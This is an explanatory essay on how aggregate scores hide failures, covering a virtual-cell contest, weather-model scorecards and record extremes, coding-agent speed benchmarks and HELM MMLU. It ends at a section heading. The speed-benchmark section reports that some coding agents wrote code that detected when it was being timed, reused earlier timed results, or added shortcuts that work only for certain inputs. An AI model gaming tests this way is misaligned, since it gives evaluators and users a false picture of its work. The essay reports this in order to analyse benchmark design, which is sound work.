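Entries closed on 5 November, and two weeks later Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencing machines, announced that its BioInsight AI Lab had won. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Arc's analysis, gives the totals. Illumina scored 0.4399, followed by FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, with 0.3348 and X-team, from the drug company Xaira Therapeutics, with 0.3263. If the total is a plain mean of the six metrics, the winner's score was on average 44% of the way from the score for predicting the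 average response to the score for repeating the experiment.

All of the top five started from the effects of the same knockdowns in other cells and adjusted them to the new cell line. Illumina used its own very large atlas of knockdown experiments, while FlowState cleaned up and merged 222 public data sets. Such data existed for nearly all the test genes, as 277 of the 300 appear in a public screen of the leukaemia line that Liu and colleagues used. The new metrics probably don't explain why the top teams shared this approach. Team Outlier had already come third in 2025 by combining measurements from other cell lines, and a contest without training data for the target cells pushes everyone towards this approach anyway. The new metrics did remove the reward for multiplying such predictions afterwards.

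DeepTech's report mentions no trick comparable to those of 2025, but it describes a choice that changes the total score without changing the predicted biology. Two entries with identical average effects can differ by 0.004 in total score depending on how they generate the individual cells around those averages. Only about 0.002 separated third place from fourth.

High scores on some metrics can still make up for low ones on others. In the real experiments, a knockdown typically changes the activity of 22 to 44 genes significantly. On the cell lines used for the leaderboard, Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500, and X-team's between 122 and 136. The metric for the set of responding genes divides the number of genes that the predicted and true sets share by the number that appear in either. Even if a predicted set of 500 contained all 44 true genes, its raw value would be 0.09,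 compared with 0.36 for a set of 122. Illumina still finished more than a tenth of a point ahead, so it must have gained much more on other metrics than it lost on this one. A lower-ranked model might be more useful to a lab that wants a short list of genes to follow up.

The totals also hide a weakness that the leading models share. Arc compared each model's predictions for the same knockdown in different cell lines. The similarity was 0.77 to 0.89 for the top ten models on the leaderboard, compared with 0.55 in the real data. The models capture what cells have in common but miss much of what is specific to each. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award event that they so far add little beyond looking up the result in another cell line. The effect was worst in U-87MG, a brain tumour line in which a typical knockdown changes 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two final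 lines. The models did markedly worse there, so the winning score of 0.44 is too optimistic for cells like those.

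## Weather models: good average accuracy and record-breaking events

The Virtual Cell Challenge's organisers needed an overall score to name a winner. Weather centres mostly need to know whether a new model is safe to switch to, so they use a scorecard, a table with a separate entry for each combination of variable, height, region and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks).

The May 2026 *Scorecard* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is a typical example. It compares versions 2 and 1.1 of ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, on two forecasts a day from January to March 2026. The rows include temperature and wind at five heights and near the ground. The columns are eleven regions, such as Europe, the tropics and the Arctic, and each region has cells for lead times of one to ten days. A cell is blue if version 2 is better and red if it is worse, and it has a frame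 if the difference is statistically significant. The scorecard has several thousand cells and doesn't combine them into a total.

Two of the metrics, root-mean-square error and the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal, measure accuracy. The third, the standard deviation of the forecast's departures from normal, measures how much the forecast varies. ECMWF colours it purple and green instead of blue and red because more variation isn't automatically better.

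Half of the scorecard compares the forecasts with measurements, and half compares them with ECMWF's analysis, a best estimate of the atmosphere that blends measurements with a short physics-based forecast. The choice of reference can change how models compare. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that a learned model looks less skilful than the physics-based one at short lead times when scored against the analysis, but not when scored against measurements.

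A scorecard can also overstate a new model's improvement if the old model is tested at a disadvantage. Both versions of AIFS started from a new kind of analysis that only version 2 had trained on. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that this change of input raised version 1's surface temperature errors by up to 20%. Part of any improvement the scorecard shows for surface temperature is therefore due to version 1's difficulty with unfamiliar input.

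Even with thousands of cells, each cell is still an average over all the days in the period. According to an ECMWF presentation, the 2026 upgrade of its physics-based model made the overall score for rain slightly worse because the model now predicts light rain more often, but forecasts of more than 10 mm a day improved. Someone worried about floods who looked only at the overall score would wrongly conclude that the forecasts they need had got worse.

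### A misplaced storm counts twice

Averaging squared errors also favours smooth forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 40 metres per second to one of ten towns along a coast, and 10 metres per second to the others. The forecaster knows that the storm will hit either Town 4 or Town 5, with equal chances.

| Forecast | Error if it hits Town 4 | Error if it hits Town 5 | Error over many such storms |
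|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in Town 4, 10 elsewhere | 0 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| 10 everywhere | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 25 in Towns 4 and 5, 10 elsewhere | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors over the ten towns. If the storm hits Town 5, the first forecast is wrong by 30 in Town 5, where it missed the storm, and by 30 in Town 4, where it predicted one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Over many storms, the first forecast does no better than one with no storm. The smeared forecast has the lowest error, although it describes weather that cannot happen and never reaches the hurricane-force threshold of 33 metres per second.

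As *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) points out, this is worse than a nuisance when a model learns by minimising squared error, because the model then learns to smear. If the real weather has a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the real weather, the mean squared error is

$$1 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma$$

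which is lowest when $\sigma = \rho$. With a correlation of 0.6, the best-scoring forecast varies only 60% as much as the weather does. The same arithmetic made a constant average beat a nearly perfect model in long Lorenz forecasts.

Leaving a weather feature out of a forecast is more likely to improve the score when the feature is small. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats a feature as a wave of height $A$ and gives the penalty for misplacing it as $A^2(1 - \cos\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is the shift as an angle (360° is a full wavelength). The penalty for leaving the wave out is $A^2/2$, so omitting it scores better once the shift exceeds 60°, a sixth of a wavelength. That is over 1,300 km for a wave 8,000 km long but only 33 km for one of 200 km, and few forecasts several days ahead place a storm that precisely.

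This is why the scorecard's measure of liveliness is useful. Clare and colleagues say that AIFS version 2 makes less smooth forecasts than its predecessor and represents the tropical circulation more realistically, but that these changes "did not translate directly into better verification scores".

### Records, and storms removed from the training data

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned models can forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's detailed physics-based forecast. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The grid cells were about 28 km across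 and covered land outside Antarctica. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can produce thousands of heat records.

Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had lower wind errors. On record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest at short lead times. The pattern was the same in the 2018 test year.

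The overall error couldn't have shown this, because the heat records make up about 0.09% of the 179 million combinations of place and time in the test year. If a model's squared errors on them were ten times the usual size, its mean squared error would rise by less than 1%.

The learned models predicted too few records, and they underestimated record heat by more when the previous record was broken by a larger margin. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft ceiling on the forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data, a limit that models based on physical equations don't have.

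Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a cleaner experiment by controlling the training data. They took the data used to train the learned model FourCastNet and removed every snapshot in which air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained one version on the full data and another with a random quarter removed but all strong storms kept. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 storms of category 5, the highest.

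All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so global accuracy would not have revealed that one of them failed on the intensity of strong storms. They were also about equally accurate on weaker cyclones and on the paths of strong ones. The versions trained with strong storms forecast the rapid strengthening of the test storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without them forecast pressures barely below 980 hectopascals, while category 5 storms in ERA5 fall below 970. When Sun and colleagues started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

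Another version of FourCastNet was trained without strong storms from the western Pacific, and one more without those from the North Atlantic. Both forecast that storms in the excluded region would strengthen, often to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. FourCastNet apparently needs strong tropical cyclones in its training data, but they don't have to come from the region being forecast.

Weather records are local, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record* that a globally trained model may have seen similar conditions elsewhere. For example, a temperature that sets a June record in Paris may be ordinary for an afternoon in Madrid. Zhang and colleagues' records therefore test how models handle rare weather, but only some of them test extrapolation in the strict sense, as Sun and colleagues did.

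### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell can also reward forecasters who always predict extremes. Suppose 5 of 100 summer days reach 41°C, the others reach 35°C, and nothing in the data distinguishes them beforehand. An honest forecaster predicts the mean of 35.3°C every day, and an alarmist predicts 41°C every day. Over all 100 days, the honest forecaster has a root-mean-square error of 1.3 degrees and the alarmist 5.8. On the five hot days alone, the honest forecaster is off by 5.7 degrees and the alarmist has no error. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) names this effect and shows that even a sound scoring rule becomes unsound when evaluators select cases by their outcome.

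The growing shortfall is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it seems. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even an ideal forecast of the mean underpredicts outcomes selected for being extreme. If forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves and have correlation $\rho$, the forecast falls short on average by $1 - \rho^2$ of the outcome's distance from normal. With a correlation of 0.95, that is about 1 degree on a day 10 degrees above normal and 1.5 degrees on a day 15 degrees above. Physics-based forecasts vary roughly as much as real weather. A forecast that does so, with the same correlation, falls short by only $1 - \rho$, about half as much. So a straight line like the one Zhang and colleagues found, and part of HRES's advantage, would appear even if the learned models extrapolated perfectly.

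Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they also compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and compared their missed records and false alarms at many warning thresholds. HRES did better in these comparisons too, so selection by outcome can't fully explain its advantage.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several methods to score forecasts for 2022 from HRES and three learned models, including the newer Aurora. Zhang is also the first author of the study of records. The following counts are per 100 heat records that occurred, calculated from the study's published rates.

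| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES catches the most records, but about two thirds of its record forecasts are wrong. It generally ranked first on error computed only on record days, a metric that leaves out all 99 false alarms.

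One proposed remedy is to choose a threshold in advance and, on all days, count only the part of the squared error beyond it. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops scores of this kind. If the threshold is a record of 40°C, forecasting 38°C when 42°C occurs gives a penalty of 4, and forecasting 42°C when 38°C occurs gives a penalty of 12. The plain squared error is 16 in both cases. This metric gives no advantage to a forecaster who exaggerates extremes, but it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. By this metric, HRES did considerably worse than all the learned models at longer lead times.

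A third metric scores each model's forecasts after converting them into probabilities, using the best possible correction for that model. On this metric, HRES no longer led consistently. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models' forecasts contain roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contain somewhat less, and that the models differ mainly in how readily they predict an extreme.

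If so, the ranking should depend on how much a missed record harms the user compared with a false alarm. By the counts in the table, HRES is the best choice for someone harmed more by a missed heat record than by about 3.3 false alarms, and Aurora is the best choice below that ratio. Someone more concerned about missed records could also use Aurora and treat a forecast slightly short of the record as a warning, which would catch more records but cause more false alarms.

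### Forecasting a probability instead

The models that Zhang, Biegert and their colleagues tested on record-breaking events each forecast a single value for a given place and time. An ensemble instead gives a set of forecasts, called members, that differ slightly in their starting points or in the model itself. If 10 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 20% costs 0.64 if the record falls and 0.04 if it doesn't. When the true chance is 20%, the honest forecast costs 0.16 on average, compared with 0.20 for always saying 0% and 0.80 for always saying 100%. Exaggeration doesn't pay, provided that the organisers count every day. To include how far a record is exceeded, they can add up the Brier scores for every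 temperature above it:

$$\int_{u}^{\infty} \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

Here $u$ is the old record, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature stays at or below $z$, and the second term is 1 if the actual temperature $x$ was at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. The formula is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, or tail score for short.

Learned ensembles do well on such scores. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 had a 24% better Brier score for record heat than the physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, while 9 to 17% were hotter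 than every member of WeatherNext 2.

A standard statistical correction, based on the physics-based ensemble's past errors, closed much of that second gap. After the correction, only 9 to 16% of records were hotter than every ensemble member had forecast. The correction also improved the ensemble's Brier score by 14%, which narrowed WeatherNext 2's lead but did not eliminate it.

Which model forecasts records better also depends on the dataset used as the truth. ERA5 has 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. WeatherNext 2, which had trained on the operational analysis, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when Wessel and colleagues scored both against that analysis. The ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times when they used ERA5 instead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, probably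 the fairest test, WeatherNext 2 led by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on a coarser grid and moved the threshold further and further beyond the old record. In forecasts of heat two days ahead, the learned models' tail scores were 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record and 55 to 62% better at two local standard deviations beyond it. This advantage would seem likely to shrink beyond the record if the learned models' forecasts were capped near the range of their training data, but it grew.

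But those percentages come mostly from days without a record. With the threshold set at the record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from assigning less probability to records that didn't happen. At the furthest threshold, only 28 cases of such heat occurred, and the physics-based ensemble had predicted more than eight times as many. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the ensemble's. That comparison is subject to the forecaster's dilemma because it includes only cases where the heat occurred, and 28 cases, perhaps from just a few heatwaves, are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the tail score combines two different achievements, fewer false alarms and better forecasts of the heat that does occur.

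The results for wind are less favourable. Three of the four learned ensembles beat the physics-based one on winds at the record, but at long lead times two of them lost this advantage on winds far beyond the record. The fourth, a small version of DeepMind's GenCast, did worse throughout.

### Hurricane paths and hurricane winds

Learned models now clearly lead in one area of dangerous weather, forecasting the paths of hurricanes. In 2025 they beat the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center at nearly every lead time, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In September, the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that DeepMind's model was again more accurate than the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. *How AI is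 transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) recounts that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first forecast a path towards Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast a path towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there.

This is consistent with the experiment that removed strong storms from the training data. Sun and colleagues explain that a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare. Their model trained without strong storms also predicted the paths correctly but failed to predict the storms' strength.

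Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found a similar split in current ensembles in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. It also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But it underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the analysis on average. In an earlier set of storms, GenCast had better overall scores around cyclones than FourCastNet 3, another learned model, but underestimated peak winds by more at short lead times. Even a score restricted to the area around a cyclone can therefore hide errors in the peak winds, which matter most for damage to buildings.

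Learned models may not always underestimate hurricane winds. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that by the end of the 2025 season DeepMind's hurricane model was already among the best at forecasting strength as well as path. The tests on record-breaking events are also becoming dated. In May 2026 ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet when it upgraded its own learned models. The older models' results are still good evidence that a model can have an excellent average and forecast extremes poorly, but we can infer little from them about the size of that gap in the models forecasters use now.

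## Speed benchmarks for coding agents: which mean, and how much the worst tasks weigh

ECMWF's weather scorecard has no total, but most leaderboards need one, and the plain average is a poor choice for some kinds of score, including running speed. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands by itself. Two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, test how much faster such agents can make real programs without changing the programs' results. The tasks come from past improvements to widely used software, such as the numerical library NumPy, so each has an expert's solution. Both benchmarks measure speedup, the old running time divided by the new one. A program that took 10 seconds and now takes 2 has a speedup of 5.

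*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks. An agent succeeds on a task if its edit keeps the program's output correct and the edited program runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's version. The aggregate score is the percentage of tasks on which it succeeds.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) scores each of its 498 tasks by dividing the agent's speedup by the expert's. If the expert made a program 5 times faster and the agent 1.2 times, the ratio is 0.24. If an edit breaks the software's tests, the benchmark treats the program as unchanged, so the ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. The aggregate score is the harmonic mean of the 498 ratios. Ma and colleagues prefer ratios to a percentage of solved tasks because ratios can keep rising after agents match the experts.

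### Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

For $n$ positive numbers $x_1$ to $x_n$, the three common means are

$$A = \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{n}, \qquad G = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n}, \qquad H = \frac{n}{1/x_1 + \dots + 1/x_n}$$

The arithmetic mean $A$ of $n$ numbers is their plain average. The geometric mean $G$ is the $n$-th root of their product, and the harmonic mean $H$ is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The three means agree only if all the numbers are equal. Otherwise $A$ is the largest and $H$ is the smallest.

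Suppose one agent makes a program four times faster and another program four times slower, while a second agent changes nothing.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of program 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Speedup of program 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **2.125** | **1** |
| **Geometric mean** | **1** | **1** |
| **Harmonic mean** | **0.47** | **1** |

Agent A wins, ties or loses depending on which mean is used. If both programs originally took a minute, they take 15 seconds and 4 minutes after Agent A's edits. The total time rises from 2 minutes to 4.25, which is a speedup of 2/4.25, or 0.47. The harmonic mean of the speedups is therefore the speedup of the whole job, provided the programs originally took equally long.

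GSO also uses the harmonic mean, but only within a task, where an edit has to pass several speed tests. Shetty and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another 10 times slower. The geometric mean of the two speedups is 10, which looks like a great success, but the harmonic mean is 0.2. They report that agents do write such edits, for instance by adding a shortcut that works only for certain inputs.

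### The dispute over computer benchmarks

Computer engineers argued about these means in the 1980s, when they wanted one number for a machine's speed. They commonly divided each program's running time by its time on a reference machine and averaged the results. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that the arithmetic mean of such normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, disagreed. His example has three computers and two programs that each perform 100 million arithmetic operations.

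| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| **Total, seconds** | **1,001** | **110** | **40** |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

(The speeds are in millions of operations per second.)

The same running times show what worried Fleming and Wallace. With Computer 1 as the reference, Computer 2 takes 10 times as long on program 1 and 0.1 times as long on program 2, which averages 5.05. With Computer 2 as the reference, Computer 1 also averages 5.05. Each machine is apparently five times slower than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, because the reference times $r_i$ cancel out when two machines are compared:

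$$\left(\prod_i \frac{a_i}{r_i}\right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left(\prod_i a_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i r_i\right)^{1/n}}$$

The denominator is the same for every machine, so changing the reference can't change their order.

Smith grants that the geometric mean is consistent but calls it "consistently wrong". He holds that the ultimate measure of a computer is the time it needs for a given amount of work. Computers 1 and 2 tie on the geometric mean, but Computer 2 finishes the two programs nine times as fast. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement with a matching example, shows that the two computers would take equally long only if someone ran the first program 100 times as often as the second. Smith also recalculated an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, in which the processor that the geometric mean ranks fastest of three takes the longest to run the weighted mix of programs.

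Smith's remedy is to add up the times first and then compare the total with a reference machine's. This also keeps the ranking independent of the reference machine, so Smith has the better argument when the workload is known, but for a coding benchmark it usually isn't. Nobody runs SWE-fficiency's 498 programs once each, and in a total that counted each program once, the longest, at 257 seconds, would make up about 12% of the time.

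Ma and colleagues cite Smith to support their use of the harmonic mean, but they divide each task's result by the expert's before averaging, which Smith advised against. Each ratio is the expert's running time divided by the agent's, so its reciprocal is the time the agent's version takes if the expert's takes one second. The harmonic mean therefore measures total time, but for an odd workload in which the expert's versions of all the programs take equally long. In that workload, a program that the expert made 1,000 times faster takes 1,000 seconds if the agent leaves it unchanged.

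Suppose two programs take 100 seconds each, and the expert gets the first down to 1 second and the other to 50. Agent C matches the expert on the second program but leaves the first unchanged. Agent D does the reverse.

| | Time, program 1 | Time, program 2 | Total | Ratios to expert | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 50 | 51 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Agent C | 100 | 50 | 150 | 0.01 and 1 | 0.02 |
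| Agent D | 1 | 100 | 101 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.67 |

Agent D's programs take a third less time than Agent C's, but its score is about 34 times as high.

### How much one task weighs

Let $t_i$ be the ratio on task $i$. The harmonic mean is $n/D$, where $D$ is the sum of all the reciprocals $1/t_i$. Each task's share of that sum is

$$w_i = \frac{1/t_i}{D}$$

These shares add up to 1 and serve as weights. Each product $w_i t_i$ equals $1/D$, so the $n$ products add up to $n/D$, which is the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is thus a weighted mean like those in the first section, except that the agent's own results set the weights and the worst result gets the largest weight. Raising $t_i$ by 1% raises the harmonic mean by about $w_i$ percent, so the share also measures how much a small improvement in $t_i$ counts.

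If an agent matches the expert on nine tasks and gets a ratio of 0.01 on a tenth, $D$ is 109. The tenth task has 92% of the weight, and the harmonic mean is 0.09, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.90.

SWE-fficiency limits this effect by clipping any ratio below 0.001 up to 0.001. The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000, so without clipping, a failed edit on that task alone would keep the aggregate at or below 0.002. With clipping, a task at 0.001 still adds 1,000 to $D$, so an agent with one such result can't score above 0.498, even if it made the other 497 programs run in zero time.

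*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates the task weights for eight models on the public leaderboard as of 30 April 2026. The worst ten of the 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight, depending on the model. For Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked first, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 carried 33.6%.

That model scored 0.225, so its $D$ was about 2,213, and the one task accounted for 746 of that. Matching the expert on it would have raised the aggregate to 0.339. If the model had scored at the limit on one of the tasks where it matched the expert, the aggregate would have fallen to 0.155 and the model would have placed third. Running twice as fast as the expert on such a task would have reduced $D$ by only 0.5 and left the score at 0.225. Ma and colleagues wanted their metric to reward agents for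 outperforming experts, but at these scores the harmonic mean hardly does.

Some models' scores also changed greatly between the 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 0.007 to 0.043, although the percentages of its edits that failed the tests, slowed the program down, sped it up or beat the expert were the same to the nearest point. Timing noise can't explain a sixfold rise, since repeated runs changed the aggregates by less than 1%. The 2025 definition of the metric includes no lower limit, so the later addition of one may explain the rise.

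### Eight models on two leaderboards

The eight models also appear on GSO's leaderboard, and the two rankings order 9 of the 28 pairs differently. The table lists the models in GSO's order, and its last three columns come from SWE-fficiency.

| Model | GSO, % | SWE-fficiency | With the limit at 0.5 | Median ratio | Tasks faster than expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 | 258 |
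| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6 | 0.102 | 0.888 | 0.993 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7 | 0.116 | 0.767 | 0.858 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8 | 0.106 | 0.818 | 0.919 | 185 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 0.031 | 0.613 | 0.497 | 38 |

The benchmarks have different tasks, so some disagreement is natural. To find out how much comes from scoring, Chen and colleagues kept the SWE-fficiency results and changed only the scoring rule. When they counted the share of tasks on which a model matched the expert, as GSO does, the disagreements fell from 9 to 6. When they instead scored GSO's results with the harmonic mean, the disagreements rose to 11.

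They also tried a smaller penalty. An agent that beats the expert on a task can lower $D$ by at most 1, so they set the lower limit at 0.5, which lets a bad result raise $D$ by at most 1 as well. Six of the eight models changed rank. Only 3 of the 28 pairs of models were then in the opposite order from GSO's, and the rank correlation with GSO rose from 0.45 to 0.90. These figures are rough with only eight models, but they suggest that a few very low ratios caused much of the disagreement.

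Chen and colleagues don't propose 0.5 as the right limit. With that limit, a program that runs at half the expert's speed lowers the score as much as one that runs at a thousandth of it. GSO's rule is harsh in another way, because it gives no credit to a program that just misses the required speed. In the original tests, Claude 4.0 produced correct code on 70% of the tasks but reached 95% of the expert's speed on fewer than 5%. The same rule prevents any single task from changing a model's GSO score by more than one point.

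In the Lorenz results, the LSTM's high average hid its lack of skill at extrapolation. SWE-fficiency's aggregate does the opposite and makes mostly good results look very poor. Ma and colleagues concluded in 2025 that agents "achieve less than 0.15× the expert speedup" on average. GPT-5 led their table with 0.150, but that was far from its typical result. It beat the expert on 46% of the tasks, and its median ratio in the later data is 0.95.

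### Slowdowns and missed speedups

There are good reasons to penalize severe slowdowns. In a job with several steps, one very slow step can cancel all the time saved on the others, as happened with Agent A's edits. When a library such as NumPy gets slower, so do the programs of everyone who updates it. Chen and colleagues consider such penalties reasonable and object mainly that readers can't tell whether a low score reflects many mediocre results or a few severe slowdowns.

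The harmonic mean is also hard to inflate by cheating. During the development of SWE-fficiency, some agents wrote code that detected when it was being timed or reused results from an earlier timed run, and Ma and colleagues had to add checks against both. If an undetected trick produced a ratio of 1,000 on one task, it would add about 2 to an arithmetic mean over 498 tasks, which is more than the 1 an agent would score by matching the expert on every task. It would lower $D$ in the harmonic mean by less than 1 compared with matching the expert on that task.

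But a ratio near zero can mean either a slowdown or a missed speedup. It can be 0.001 because the agent made a program 1,000 times slower where the expert barely improved it, or because the agent changed nothing where the expert found a thousandfold speedup. A user would be angry about the slowdown and might never notice the missed speedup, yet both add 1,000 to $D$. Only 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's edits, or about five tasks, passed the tests and left the program slower. Most of its results below the expert's were therefore missed speedups, but those five tasks could include the one that carried a third of the weight.

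In practice, a developer would time an edit before accepting it and reject it if it made the program slower, so the worst outcome would be keeping the original program. This weakens the case for very large penalties, but not when an agent changes software unsupervised or when an edit slows the program on inputs that nobody timed.

### Expert solutions on other machines

GSO and SWE-fficiency both compare agents with an expert's solution, so the comparison depends on how reliably that solution runs faster than the original code. Chen and colleagues tested this for both benchmarks and for a third, SWE-Perf, whose 140 tasks use the software's ordinary tests to measure speed. They ran each expert solution three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors released between 2019 and 2025. They then checked whether the solution still met the benchmark's rule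 for selecting the task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Always faster than the original | Always met the benchmark's own rule | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

A serious problem with SWE-Perf is that half of its expert solutions barely changed the running time or made it worse. Its timings varied less between runs than those of the other two benchmarks, but even a little noise hides gains this small. An agent may therefore fail to match one of these solutions even if its code is just as fast.

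GSO's result of 39 valid tasks out of 102 looks worse than it is, because a task counted as valid only if its solution met the rule in all twelve runs. A solution that meets the rule 97% of the time has only a 69% chance of passing twelve independent runs. The rule is also strict, generally requiring every speed test in a task to run at least 1.2 times as fast as the original code. Most solutions that broke the rule were still faster than the original code every time.

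The variation could still matter for GSO's pass mark. The expert's typical solution cuts a program's running time to about 46% of the original, with a standard deviation between runs of about 4 percentage points, or 8% of the new running time. That is larger than the 5% margin between matching the expert and failing. Part of the variation cancels out because GSO times the agent's and the expert's versions on the same machine. Shetty and colleagues found that their success rates held up on machines with 16, 32 and 64 processor cores, but Chen and colleagues varied the type of processor, which can favour one way of speeding up a program over another.

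## HELM MMLU: turning several metrics into one ranking

The speed benchmarks average ratios of running times, which are all the same kind of quantity, but HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) reports metrics with no common unit. HELM is an open-source testing program from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Its first version measured accuracy, calibration (whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, according to *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023).

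HELM MMLU applies the program to MMLU, the multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. Mai and Liang (2024) explain in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that they set it up because developers tested their own models in ways that made the scores hard to compare. Google, for instance, compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% under an elaborate prompting method with GPT-4's score under a plain one. Gemini Ultra got 83.7% with the plain method. HELM gives all models the same five sample questions per subject and almost the same instructions, and expects a single letter as the answer. Mai and Liang added an instruction for Claude 3 because it was replying in full sentences.

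Mai and Liang compare the models by accuracy, but HELM also records how many seconds a model takes and how many bytes its answer contains, where one byte is one ordinary character. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used HELM's records to study the effects of merging accuracy, time and length into one ranking. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and HELM's leaderboards have taken no new results since June 2026 under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The results therefore don't show which model is best now, but the mathematics applies to any set of models.

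### Why ranks look like a way out

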